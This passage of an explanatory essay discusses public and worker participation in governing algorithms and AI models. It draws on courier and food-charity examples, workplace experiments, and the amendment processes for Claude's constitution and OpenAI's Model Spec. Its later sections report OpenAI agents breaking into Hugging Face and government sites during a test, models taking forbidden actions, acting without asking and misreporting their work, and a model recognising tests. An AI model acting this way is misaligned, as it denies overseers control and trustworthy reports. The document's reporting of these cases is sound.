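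Bachmann and colleagues doubt that equal votes, the obvious alternative, are always right, because an AI system may affect some people much more than others. They also point out that a system can treat people equally by ignoring all of them.

If votes depend on how much each person has at stake, someone has to measure that stake. The courier company could give drivers votes according to their hours, so that Ana, who works 40 hours a week, has five times as many as Ben, who works eight. But Ben may work so little because the formula gives him few jobs. In that case, the drivers it disadvantages most would have the least say in changing it.

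The charity's staff got the largest share of the vote partly because they know the service well. That knowledge helps them judge which deliveries are likely to fail, but it doesn't make their view of how to weigh distance against need more important than a pantry's. The charity could have used the staff's estimates of what would happen without giving their priorities extra weight.

The charity's staff also represented the operator. Bachmann and colleagues leave the developer out of the voting in their model because the developer already decides how the system works. The charity instead gave its staff 46% of the vote and the final decision. In the first example, removing the staff's votes would leave B as everyone's first choice.

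Bachmann and colleagues want people to settle the shares democratically, for instance through a council that discusses the question with expert advice. This doesn't completely solve the problem, since someone must first decide who sits on the council and how it votes. The charity had the same difficulty on a small scale, because it averaged the participants' proposed shares and the researchers had chosen that rule.

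### What would settle the choice

Lee and colleagues tested only one rule and one set of vote shares on the charity's past donations. They could use the same models and records to rerun the test with equal shares, with no votes for staff, and with other rules. If the recommended organisations hardly changed, there would be little reason to argue about shares. If some kinds of organisation gained or lost a lot, participants should see those results before they choose.

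A second experiment could test for cheating. Researchers would pay some participants a bonus whenever a certain kind of organisation got a donation, and let them update their answers over several months. If these participants did no better than others with similar priorities but no bonus, that would be good evidence for Lee and colleagues' claim.

An AI developer could train several models on the same ratings, each with a different rule for combining them, then ask people from each group to compare the models blind. Bachmann and colleagues also propose measuring how often a person would have got a better result by not taking part, which can happen under some voting rules. They suggest checking as well whether people prefer the answers a system gives when it ignores their input.

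Researchers can find out what voting arrangements people will accept, though no experiment can prove that a full-time driver deserves more votes than a weekend driver. They could ask participants to agree on how to combine priorities and divide the votes before anyone knows who will win, then ask the losers a few months later if they would agree to the same arrangement again. If most would, the operator has a good reason to keep it. Otherwise, the result supports Himmelreich's view that elected institutions should settle the larger conflicts.

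## What happens when participants' priorities cost the operator?

Suppose the courier company sets up a drivers' panel and promises to consider its proposals. The panel reports that drivers keep cancelling jobs at one badly lit warehouse, and suggests that the program offer those jobs only in daylight. Cancellations fall. This is a shared gain, because the drivers have helped the company get more of what it already wanted.

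The panel then asks for a higher c, so that drivers who have waited a long time get the next job. If customers don't notice the few extra minutes, the company earns the same whether Ana or Ben turns up, so it can leave the choice to the drivers.

Later the panel asks the company to pay drivers for waiting time and to let the panel veto changes to the formula. If the company agreed, it would lose money and some control over the formula.

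An operator can welcome participants for years without revealing how it would treat a costly demand. Some earlier examples sort as follows.

| Who asked | What they wanted | Kind of request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in OpenAI's survey | Clearer wording of rules OpenAI already intended | Shared gain | OpenAI adopted several clarifications |
| The food charity's participants | A particular balance of distance and need | Free choice | The staff welcomed it, but the charity's current tool ranks recipients differently |
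| Deliveroo riders in Bologna | No loss of shifts after an illness or strike | Costly demand | A court ruled the ranking unlawful |
| Google employees | No military AI contract | Costly demand | Google let the contract lapse and ruled out AI for weapons, then dropped that commitment in 2025 |

OpenAI also declined to tailor political content to particular audiences, but it cited the risk of manipulation, so the refusal is weak evidence about how it treats costs.

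### An agreement in three German factories

The most direct test of whether consultation can satisfy both sides is an OECD laboratory experiment in three German manufacturing firms, described in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025). The researchers simulated an algorithmic management system and altered it in ways that affected both the firm's productivity and the quality of the workers' jobs. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how such a system should operate. They agreed on a design that, in their judgement, kept the productivity gains and made the jobs better.

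Nobody measured those gains on a working production line. Suppose new software raises a line's output from 100 parts an hour to 110, and the workers ask for longer gaps between tasks, which lowers it to 108. Everyone involved might sincerely say that the design had kept the gains, but the firm would make 4,000 fewer parts over 2,000 working hours. Managers who liked the design in a simulation might like it less after seeing a year of production figures.

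The works councils' legal rights also gave the managers a reason to look for a compromise. The same discussion might go differently in a firm where managers could ignore what the workers said. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more people and in other sectors and countries.

The agreement benefited both managers and workers, or came close to it. This is still useful to know, because each side may assume that whatever helps the other must hurt them, and so never look for a design that suits both. But an experiment in finding such designs can't show what managers do when no design suits both.

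### Whom firms consult

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises the organisation's survey of managers. Almost two-thirds of firms reported consulting workers or their representatives about algorithmic management tools, and nearly 90% reported having at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel.

TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a response from the body that represents trade unions at the OECD, gives the consultation figure as 63% but adds that firms mainly consult managers, not other workers. A company could therefore count as having consulted its staff if it asked only its shift managers about new scheduling software. The managers might like the software because it fills every Saturday automatically, while the people who work those Saturdays may not have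 heard of it.

The managers in the survey reported whether consultation took place, but the published figures don't show whether it changed anything. The OECD says more research is needed on how well such measures work. In a Finnish survey described by FEPS, a European think tank, fewer than half of the workers were satisfied with their employer's communication or felt they could influence decisions about algorithms. Finland has strong unions, so workers elsewhere may well feel they have even less influence.

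Workers sometimes affect these decisions without a formal say. When the OECD asked managers at firms without such tools why they had none, high cost was the leading reason in every country. Staff resistance came second in France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain, and a lack of skills came second in the United States. Some firms that faced resistance presumably gave up software they wanted, and this is the survey's best evidence of operators making a sacrifice. But resistance can only keep a tool out. A driver who refuses to use the dispatch program hasn't told the company to raise c, and if the company later installs it anyway, c will be whatever the supplier set.

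### Votes on pay and bonuses

Two experiments gave workers real decisions and measured what followed. Neither involved an algorithm, but both let workers decide something that managers usually control.

Mellizo, Carpenter and Matthews (2017), in *Ceding control*, randomly assigned people to be managers or workers in experimental firms, where output depended on the workers' effort. In some firms the manager alone chose the pay scheme, while in others the workers voted on it. Output was between 7 and 12 percentage points higher in the firms where workers voted.

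This evidence suggests that letting workers decide how they are paid can benefit both them and the manager, even though it looks costly beforehand. But the experimenters decided which managers would give up control. A real manager would have to choose to do so without knowing whether workers would put in more effort, and would risk them voting for a scheme the firm can't afford. The experiment doesn't show whether many operators would take that risk.

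The second experiment took place in working firms in India. In *Power to the Personnel?*, Kala and McKelway (2026) compared different ways of giving out bonuses for good work. According to a summary of the paper by the research library Altiorem, they worked with Obeetee, India's largest carpet manufacturer, which buys hand-knotted carpets from hundreds of small suppliers. The programme ran in 125 of these suppliers, most of which had 10 to 20 workers. Every two weeks for 12 weeks, each firm gave a bonus worth about 10% of its workers' average monthly earnings. To be eligible, a worker had to turn up on at least a third of working days.

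The researchers randomly assigned each firm one of three ways to pick the winner: a vote by the workers, a choice by the manager, or a public lottery. The lottery firms show what happens when people receive the same money by chance.

| | Workers voted | Manager chose |
|---|---|---|
| What winners tended to have | Good attendance, more social ties, readiness to share the bonus for votes | Good attendance and high productivity |
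| Repeat winners | 23% | 7% |
| Attendance compared with lottery firms | 4.1 percentage points higher | 1.4 points lower |
| Daily earnings compared with lottery firms | ₹19 higher | ₹28 higher |

Both groups rewarded people for turning up, but only managers also favoured the most productive weavers. When managers chose, productivity (knots woven per day, adjusted for the difficulty of the carpet) was 6% higher than in the lottery firms. But work-related conversations between weavers also fell by 39%, and more weavers thought the manager was rewarding personal relationships.

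Where workers voted, some traded votes for a share of the bonus. For example, a weaver could promise six colleagues ₹50 each from a ₹600 bonus and keep ₹300 if they elected her. The summary treats this as collusion, and for the firm it is, because the money no longer rewards good work. But the weavers may have seen the vote as a way to turn the bonus into shared income. Sharing was common even in lottery firms, where 72% of workers said that winners did it, and people on low and irregular incomes have good reason to share a windfall.

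It is hard to say whether the vote cost the firms anything. In the lottery firms, only 48.3% of workers were present on an average day, and absences make it hard to meet deadlines. A firm short of weavers might do better with the vote, and one with enough weavers but slow looms with the manager's choice.

The researchers also asked managers and workers which method they would want in future. In the lottery firms, 80% of managers and 59% of workers chose the vote. Support for the vote was about 40 percentage points lower among managers who had been choosing the winners themselves, which the summary attributes to their having seen the effect on productivity. Many managers seem to have been willing to leave the bonus to the workers until they learned that doing so might lower productivity. This is some of the best evidence that goodwill towards participation falls when managers see what it costs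 the firm, although it concerns a bonus in small workshops and records what managers wanted, not what they later did.

### Designs that no platform has adopted

Gig platforms should provide a harder test, since drivers' pay is an expense for the platform. In *Algorithmic Management Reimagined for Workers and by Workers* (2022), Angie Zhang and colleagues, including Lee from the food charity study, worked with ride-hailing drivers on ideas for software that would put the drivers' well-being first. There appears to be no published report of a platform adopting any of them.

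This isn't quite evidence of refusal, because the drivers were working with researchers, and a platform that hadn't joined the project didn't have to accept or reject their ideas. But a platform that wanted such ideas could have used them at little expense, since the research was already done.

Research on ordinary employers has a similar gap. *The Algorithm and the Crowd* describes a prototype staff-scheduling system that takes account of workers' preferences, collects their feedback and shows them how it reaches decisions. Workers were highly satisfied with it. But a prototype doesn't show whose preferences will prevail when an employer has to fill a night shift that nobody wants.

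### Who can change an AI model's principles

Some changes to a model's principles could drive away an AI developer's customers, require expensive training or prevent the company from changing its mind later. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported making such a change because the public asked for it. Their rules for amending the documents that set out these principles give some idea of what would happen if the public did ask.

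Anthropic itself revises Claude's constitution. The company calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude, and expects to change it in important ways as its understanding improves. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed fifteen external reviewers in the acknowledgements. They include a Catholic pastor in California with a master's degree in computer science and mathematics, and an Irish Catholic bishop with a background in moral theology. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* mentions experts in law, psychology and philosophy. Such reviewers may improve the text a great deal, but they are advisers. An analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, leaves open whether outsiders who examine the constitution will have any real authority to amend it.

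Anthropic has also released the text for anyone to copy and rewrite. A union or a school could publish a better version, but that wouldn't change how Claude behaves, because only Anthropic decides what Claude learns from.

Staff from several OpenAI departments approve changes to the Model Spec, and dozens of employees have written parts of it. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to feedback forms, published criticism and its exercises in public input. In 2025, when it described its early pilot studies, it said it wanted to consider much broader public input. All of these are ways to persuade OpenAI, and none would let outsiders overrule it.

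OpenAI's timetable also favours requests that take little work. The company usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of what its models do now. A clearer rule about medical advice fits that schedule, but a request that needed a year of new research would have to wait until OpenAI decided, for its own reasons, to do the research.

The Model Spec contains a promise that could cost OpenAI a lot of money. Under "No other objectives", the company promises to make responses serve the user's benefit, not revenue or time on its site that does the user no good. A chatbot that kept people talking longer would presumably be worth more to advertisers and investors. So a developer can accept a costly principle without anyone forcing it to. But OpenAI wrote this promise and can revise it. Publication offers some protection, because OpenAI has to change the text openly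 and critics can then object, which will deter a company that cares more about the criticism than the money.

Both documents also have limited scope. Claude's constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the models Anthropic builds for specialised uses don't fully fit it. The Model Spec covers how OpenAI's models should behave, but not other parts of its products, such as memory and monitoring. A company could therefore give the public a veto over its document and still make some of the decisions people cared about elsewhere. A drivers' panel with full control of a, b and c would have the same problem if the company began to hide the best jobs in a separate app.

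One public suggestion did reach a commercial model. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced a new principle encouraging respect for disability rights and credited the Collective Constitutional AI experiment as the source. Few customers would have objected to the principle, so Anthropic gave up little by adopting it. Two years later Anthropic replaced its list of principles with its current constitution, and the people who had voted in the experiment had no say in whether their contribution was kept.

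Some people think Anthropic is right to keep this freedom for now. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that the United States Constitution gets some of its power from being difficult to amend, but calls Claude's "at best a second draft" and considers it far too early to make it hard to change. That is a strong argument against making the whole text hard to change, because Anthropic should be able to correct a principle the same day if it turns out to make Claude refuse to help people in an emergency. The argument is weaker against making a few promises to outsiders hard to change, such as a period of notice before the company removes something the public asked for. Anthropic could still correct its mistakes quickly under a rule that covered only those removals and made an exception for safety.

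### Employees who wanted a slower pace

AI developers' own employees may have the most influence over them. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about the pace of AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

The letter was worker voice on a scale the industry had seldom seen. Skilled researchers have some bargaining power because their employers would struggle to replace them. But the letter was not an attempt to change what models aim at, and an engineer could sign it while agreeing with all of the Model Spec.

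The endorsements are also hard to interpret. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to a faster rival. That risk is much smaller if every developer slows down together, and a company gives up almost nothing by endorsing the idea. To learn whether the letter influenced either company, one would have to find a release the company delayed or a contract it gave up because its employees had asked.

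Employees don't represent everyone else. Many hold shares in their companies, and few will have an AI system screen their job applications or decide on their benefits. Employees may speak up for the people these systems affect, as Google's staff did over drone warfare in 2018, but those people can't vote employees out for failing to do so.

### Does trust pay for the concessions?

Supporters of voluntary participation reasonably reply that operators benefit when people trust a system and are willing to use it, so many demands that look costly will pay for themselves. *Take the mic* (2025), by the American advocacy group TechEquity, cites research in which workplace technology was more likely to succeed when it took workers' needs into account. It also mentions AI systems that put patients at risk by overriding nurses' expertise. A hospital that had listened to its nurses would have had a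 safer system and angered them less. The OECD also thinks consultation can make workers more willing to accept new technology.

Some of the evidence may reflect good management rather than consultation. Well-run firms probably consult more and also install software more competently, so their systems might have succeeded without consultation. The pay-scheme experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random which firms would vote, and it found a benefit. The reply is therefore probably right about some demands, but it is hard to know which ones.

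If customers do notice the extra wait at the higher c, refunds for late deliveries cost the company $600 a day. Drivers are happier with the new rule, so fewer leave, which saves the company $200 a day in recruitment. The drivers value the fairer distribution of work at $1,000 a day. C is the cost to the operator, B is what it gets back and G is the gain to participants.

- The company will raise c voluntarily if B is greater than C. Here B is 200 and C is 600, so it won't.
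- The company and its drivers would be better off taken together if B + G is greater than C. Here 200 + 1,000 is greater than 600, so they would.

The argument from trust is that the company's benefit, B, is often larger than operators expect. If the company finds that it is really saving $700 a day on recruitment, both it and the workers gain, and nobody needs to force the company. If B really is $200 a day, explaining the benefits of trust more clearly won't help, because the company already understands them and would still lose $400 a day.

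The drivers could offer to make up the difference. Suppose they handle 2,000 jobs a day and agree to take 25 cents less for each. The company gets $500 a day, which more than covers its loss, and the drivers are still $500 a day better off than before. But no driver can make this offer alone. The drivers need a body that can negotiate for all of them and some assurance that the company won't take the 25 cents and then lower c again in the spring. A union contract can provide both, unlike a survey. Not every driver will like the bargain, since Ana, for example, may lose jobs to Ben and also earn 25 cents less on each job she keeps.

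The argument from trust also depends on whether the people affected are the developer's customers. An AI developer has a commercial reason to keep the trust of paying users, who can switch to another chatbot. A job applicant whose CV goes through an employer's screening product isn't the developer's customer, and may not know which company made the model. If treating her more fairly costs money, the developer gets little of it back unless journalists or regulators take an interest. The argument is therefore weakest for people who can't avoid a system, even though they have the best claim to a say in it.

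People can also trust an operator for bad reasons. A company that holds a friendly consultation and changes nothing may gain as much goodwill as one that makes real concessions, at least until participants check what changed. At the food charity, participants' trust rose before the algorithm had allocated any donations. An operator that already has participants' trust has less reason to make concessions.

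### What would settle the question

The best evidence would be a change that the people affected had asked for, that cost the operator a known amount, and that was still in force some years later. A platform that works in forty cities could run an experiment to produce such evidence. Drivers' panels in every city would draw up proposals, and an independent accountant would estimate the cost of each before the company replied. In twenty cities chosen at random, the company would only have to consider the proposals. In the other twenty, it would have to adopt any that won two-thirds of the panel's votes and cost less than an agreed sum.

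Researchers would then compare proposals of similar cost. If the company adopted about as many expensive proposals where it was free to refuse as where it was not, and kept them for two years, consultation would be enough for a platform like this one. If it adopted cheap proposals everywhere but expensive ones only where it had to, those who say participants need the power to compel the company would be right. Two years is a sensible minimum because a company can afford expensive proposals in a good year and drop them later.

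The researchers should also count the expensive proposals that each panel made. Drivers who expect a refusal may stop making them, and the company would then look cooperative because it had none to reject. A platform that agreed to such a study would probably be more open to its drivers than most, so a bad result would be more informative than a good one.

AI developers could begin with simpler disclosures. OpenAI, for example, has already published which of its survey's proposals it adopted, deferred and declined. It could add an estimate of what each would have cost and report every year which changes were still in the Model Spec. One expensive change that lasted would disprove the claim that developers never give anything up voluntarily. Several years of reports would show how often they do.

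## What changes when the system is a general-purpose AI model?

A courier company could start this week if it wanted its drivers to choose c, the weight on waiting time. It has a list of its drivers, who all know what an hour of waiting costs them and would soon notice if jobs went to the wrong people. They could refuse to drive if the company ignored them. If they chose 0.3, the program would use exactly 0.3. An AI developer that asks the public to choose its model's principles has few of these advantages, although some of the differences are smaller than they look.

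### Who belongs to the deciding group

412 Food Rescue could name the groups its matching program would affect, and it knew it had left out the people who eat the food. An AI developer can list its customers, but its model also affects translators who lose work to it and job applicants who never learn that an employer used it.

In the summer of 2026, some of the people affected by AI models were bystanders. While taking a cybersecurity test, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the Australian government and the United Nations later discovered that OpenAI's agents had used similar but less extensive techniques to get into their websites. Many of the known incidents involved models that OpenAI never planned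 to release, so even a panel of all its customers would have had no reason to discuss those models.

Political theorists use the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of deciding who should decide. A vote can't settle who gets to vote, because holding one requires a list of voters. The usual answer is to include everyone the decision affects. Mushkani and colleagues take this view, as do Bachmann and colleagues, who count the public at large among a system's stakeholders.

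The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that who is affected by a decision depends on what the group decides. For example, letting a model rank job applicants would affect millions of applicants who would otherwise have nothing to do with it. The developer can't tell which people to invite until the decision has been made. Goodin concluded that the group should include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which on most large questions means nearly everyone in the world.

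Mushkani and colleagues base their proposed right to AI on the philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city", the idea that residents should shape a city instead of leaving it to planners and markets. But a city has a boundary and some record of who lives inside it, both of which a model on sale in most countries lacks. Bachmann and colleagues add that companies build and use AI through a global supply chain, which makes the affected people harder to find.

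A developer's choice of whom to consult can change the result. About a third of the people in OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. If 80% of Americans and 40% of everyone else supported a rule, it would have 53% support in a sample that is one-third American and 42% in a sample that matches the world's population. A developer could defend the first sample by pointing to where its users live and the second by pointing to the people who don't use its model.

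Neither sample would include people who are not yet born. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner who speaks for them and can make recommendations to public bodies, but can't overrule those bodies. An AI panel could reserve a seat for someone in a similar role, though that person would have to guess what future people will want.

Supporters of participation can reply that democracies have never solved the boundary problem either. Most national borders come from wars and treaties, and elections within them are still better than no elections. This is a good reason not to wait for a perfect list of voters, but the unsolved problem still limits what a developer can claim from a panel. If all the courier company's drivers vote on c, the company can say that its drivers chose the weight. A developer that has asked a thousand people can say only what those people thought, and perhaps what others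 would have said.

### Eight factors and open-ended behaviour

The charity's participants weighed eight factors they could picture, such as travel time and poverty. Eight factors make 28 pairs that might conflict. The 75 principles in Anthropic's public constitution make 2,775 pairs, too many for any participant to think through.

*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) argues that participation becomes difficult when people are asked about a model that has no particular use. A foundation model, which is much the same thing as a general-purpose AI model, is a large model that other people build products on. The paper gives the example of a high-school teacher who is asked whether it is more important for a language model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. Her experience hardly helps her answer. If someone asks her about a tutoring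 program for her own classroom, she can say which pupils would copy its answers and which would be too embarrassed to use it. The paper also cites experiments in which people reacted differently to an AI system in an abstract exercise and in a realistic task.

The long lists of principles may come down to a few underlying concerns. In *C3AI*, a study of how to write and test AI constitutions, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 495 statements from existing constitutions, public submissions and psychology, and narrowed them to 185 principles. They had a small language model use each principle to choose between two possible responses in 1,800 conversations, then grouped the principles that tended to go together into six clusters. If the public only had to weigh six concerns, its job would be much more like the charity's.

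However, one of the six clusters is a mixture that the researchers could only label "diverse principles". The clusters also show which principles one language model treats as similar, and people might group them differently. The charity could look up travel times and poverty rates, but nobody can look up how much an answer reflects "ethics, freedoms and rights", another of the clusters.

People may not need to understand every principle to have a useful say, just as voters choose governments without understanding the tax code. This comparison better supports relying on representatives, who have time and staff to study the details, than having the public write the objective itself, as the charity's participants did.

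### Noticing when something goes wrong

If the charity's program sends frozen chickens to a pantry with no freezer, the pantry's staff will phone that afternoon because they know what went wrong and whom to tell.

Suppose an AI developer adds a principle about caution, and the model now responds to one in every thousand health questions by sending the person to a doctor they don't need. Someone who asks 50 health questions a year will get this bad advice about once in 20 years and will have no reason to attribute it to the principle. If the model answers 10 million health questions a day, it will give this advice 10,000 times a day, and doctors will notice only that they have more patients.

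The developer could detect the change by running the model with and without the principle and comparing the answers. If it published such comparisons, the public would know more about the effects of its choices than the charity's participants did, since they saw only a simulation. Nothing technical prevents this, but the developer controls what it measures and releases. Its records also end with the conversation, so they don't show whether the patient was ill, or what happened to an applicant whom an employer rejected on the model's advice.

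People outside the company can collect some of this information. For banks that use language models to detect fraud, Suresh and colleagues suggest test purchases by customers from groups at high risk of unfair refusals, a public hotline, and formal reports from organisations that represent particular groups. A working group would then look for patterns that a single report would not reveal, such as 500 declined cards in the same neighbourhood, which could suggest a fault in the system. This works best for events that people notice, such as refusals, and less well for advice that is slightly worse than it should be.

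### A year and seven weeks

Lee and colleagues worked with 23 people for a year. On the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests of AI models, a lead lasted a median of about seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. A panel that spent a year on one model's principles would probably finish after the developer had replaced that model.

This happens quickly. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, cancelled the next version the same month, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

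Principles can outlast models, though. People who think a chatbot shouldn't lie don't have to decide this again for every release, and a developer can train each new model on the same principles. New abilities are a harder problem because they raise questions those principles don't cover. In 2023, Anthropic's participants voted on rules for a chatbot. By 2026, developers also had to decide what an agent may do without asking when it can use other companies' services, and a vote about chatbots gives little guidance on that.

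The pace is also partly the developers' choice. OpenAI went nearly two months without a planned upgrade because the model wasn't safe enough, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have said it would make sense to slow down. A standing panel that already knew the subject could give useful advice in two months, even if a new one couldn't. But Bloomberg describes the two companies as competing fiercely for business customers, so neither will want to be the only one waiting for a panel. The courier company's drivers can take a month to argue about c because the old formula will keep working in the meantime.

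### What the public can withhold

Drivers can stop a company's deliveries for a day by staying at home. Users of an AI model can cancel their subscriptions, but many would have to do so to affect the company much. If all thousand people in OpenAI's survey had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled together, the company would have lost $240,000 a year. In November 2026 it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Bystanders and job applicants who don't subscribe to the model can't apply this pressure.

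People can also withhold their writing, which developers need for training. A single writer who objects to a developer copying her work would have to sue, which most writers cannot afford, so the copying continues. For journalists, Suresh and colleagues propose that a body such as the NewsGuild, an American media union, assemble its members' work into a licensed collection and demand that developers remove unlicensed copies from their training data. Developers would then pay to keep using the work. A technique called SILO keeps such material in a separate store that the model searches when it answers, so the owners can remove it later.

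This is the closest thing the public has to a strike, but if a newspaper withdraws its archive, developers still have plenty of other text. Success may also bring money instead of influence. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The authors got compensation and a promise that Anthropic would destroy the pirated files, but no part in deciding Claude's principles. Screenwriters had to go on strike to win rules on AI.

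Towns can refuse permission for data centres, though they are more likely to bargain over water and electricity than over a model's behaviour. The public as a whole can withhold legal permission to sell a product, which no developer can ignore. But people use this power through parliaments and regulators, which is how Himmelreich thinks they should control AI anyway.

### Whether the system does what people agreed

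The charity's learned models sometimes mispredicted what participants wanted, but the program computed the models' votes exactly and in the same way every time. A language model, however, may not learn the principles written for it.

Kyrychenko and colleagues tried to measure how well models follow the principles they are trained on. They took a small open model and trained one version on 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution and another on 15 of them, chosen to avoid repetition. The two trained models and the original answered the same 300 requests, from a dataset about avoiding harmful replies. For each of the 58 principles, another language model compared a trained model's answers with the original's and picked the ones that fit the principle better. If the training had made no difference, it would have picked the trained model's answers about 50% of the time.

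| Principle | Wins after training on 58 principles | Wins after training on 15 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aggression | 62.7% | 63.3% |
| Caution about medical advice | 62.0% | 63.3% |
| Respect for human rights | 34.3% | 30.7% |
| Friendliness | 25.7% | 23.3% |
| Putting humanity first | 24.7% | 24.3% |
| Ethical sensitivity | 23.3% | 21.0% |
| Average of all 58 | 45.5% | 45.9% |

On this measure, training the model on a constitution made it slightly worse at following it overall. The model tended to improve on specific rules about what to avoid and get worse on broad rules about doing good, but the principle with the worst result, which concerned ethical sensitivity, was also about what to avoid.

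In a separate test, principles that described good behaviour were better than those that described bad behaviour at leading a language model to choose the responses people had preferred. So the wording that best matched people's preferences was often the kind that the trained models followed poorly. This matters for public input because over half the principles in Anthropic's public constitution encourage good behaviour.

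The experiment used small models, a simple training method and a small model as the judge, so larger commercial models may do much better. The judge may also rate a model as unfriendly because it has learned to refuse dangerous requests, even if it hasn't ignored any principle. The training did make the model safer in other tests. Its score for resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.45 to 0.58 with 58 principles and to 0.68 with 15. The shorter list did as well as the full one on most measures, which suggests that the number of principles the public contributes is a poor measure of its influence, because many of them may add nothing to the others.

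OpenAI's recent models show the same problem at the other end of the scale. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it does anything it isn't permitted to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These results come from a single test, designed by the company that was selling the model.

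The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model would push ahead with a task without asking the user, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. It also wasn't always honest about what it had done. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI presumably wanted the same restraint from both models, but its training didn't reliably produce it.

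According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that can do this may behave better in tests than in ordinary use, so even the developer can't be sure how closely it follows the written principles.

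Careful testing can make up for inexact training, as it did when OpenAI's tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, but someone has to decide what counts as passing. Jain told reporters that there is a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning that a model gives up when a task becomes difficult. How much laziness to accept for a given reduction in risk is a value judgement, like the courier company's choice between distance and waiting time, and OpenAI made it when it set the standard for passing. A public panel that controls only the wording of a principle has no say in that judgement. It might have more influence if it helped to decide which failures should stop a release and how often they may occur.

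### Taking part at the level of a hospital or newsroom

Suresh and colleagues reviewed the main ways outsiders contribute to foundation models, such as rating answers, voting on principles and red teaming, in which developers invite people to look for a model's weaknesses. Most of these methods only consult people. The researchers argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far any community can shape a model that is supposed to work for everyone. Companies have little reason to share control, especially if they aren't liable for what their customers do with the model. But a charity or government that built such a model would face the same limit, because people know their own work and surroundings best, and a model meant for everyone has to leave out most of that knowledge.

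They therefore want most participation to happen closer to where people use AI. Above the base model they add a "subfloor", a layer for each field, such as health care or journalism. Non-profits, unions, local governments or community groups would own it, and it could include shared data, adapted models, tests and rules. Above that is the "surface", a single application in a particular place.

One of their examples is software that writes notes from the audio of medical appointments. It has to work for many dialects and accents, but a single clinic has too few recordings to check this, and the base model's developer knows too little about the patients. Patient organisations could pool recordings from their own communities and name the risks that worry them most. A group in a mainly Black area might choose maternal health, and one for Asian-American immigrants might choose mental health. Together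 they would adapt a shared speech-recognition model and test it for both concerns. Patients and staff at each hospital would then decide whether to use the software.

This would restore several of the food charity's advantages. A hospital knows roughly who its patients are, a doctor can spot a mistake in a note, and people can discuss a rule like "don't repeat known biases in judging pain" from experience. A developer would also find it harder to ignore several such groups acting together than a thousand separate users.

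But the proposal leaves a lot undecided. A counselling chatbot in a school could belong to health or to education, and Suresh and colleagues don't know how to draw such lines. They also don't say who is responsible when a harmful answer originates in the base model but reaches a patient through a charity's adapted version. A layer that covers a very broad domain, such as the whole English language, could concentrate power again, and companies could use any layer as a show of participation. Their case studies are hypothetical, although they discussed each with an expert in the field.

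Some decisions have to be made in the base model. The patients at one hospital could have turned down GPT-6.1 Astra, but they couldn't have made it honest about its actions. Many people also use a chatbot directly, without a hospital or newsroom in between. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a lump depends only on OpenAI's choices, unless OpenAI has agreed to adopt rules that a health group wrote.

### AI stand-ins for participants

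AI might also help participation keep up with AI development. The charity already used models to vote in place of real people, and some researchers now use language models to answer in people's place. Delgado and colleagues question how much such simulated participants can contribute to the design of AI.

Language models can simulate people's survey answers fairly accurately when they are given long interviews with those people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model answer survey questions as each of them would. The simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The results are worse when the model has only a short description, such as a person's age and party. James Bisbee and colleagues tried this in *Synthetic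 Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024) and found that the averages were close to a real survey's, but the answers varied too little and changed when they repeated the exercise months later.

If simulated people were good stand-ins for real ones, a developer could ask a thousand of them to assess a new model's behaviour overnight. The simulated people could read all 75 principles and compare thousands of sample answers, which would help with both pace and legibility.

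More stand-ins don't necessarily make the result more reliable, though. If 101 of them each had a 70% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, and their errors were independent, the majority would almost always be right. If they all ran on the same language model and got the same questions wrong, the majority would be wrong 30% of the time, just like a single stand-in. The developer might also supply that language model, so that one of its products would be used to evaluate the others on the public's behalf.

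Stand-ins also can't rethink their priorities or come to trust the operator by taking part, as some of the charity's participants did. A simulation based on someone's old interview can't draw on that person's considered views about a new kind of agent, and a simulated driver can't refuse to drive. A more defensible arrangement would use stand-ins to find the proposals most likely to divide people, then have a randomly chosen panel of real people judge them. The panel would also judge a random sample of the other proposals to check for disagreements the stand-ins missed.

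### The conditions side by side

Better institutions could make up for some of these differences, but each one changes what an AI developer can take from the workplace cases.

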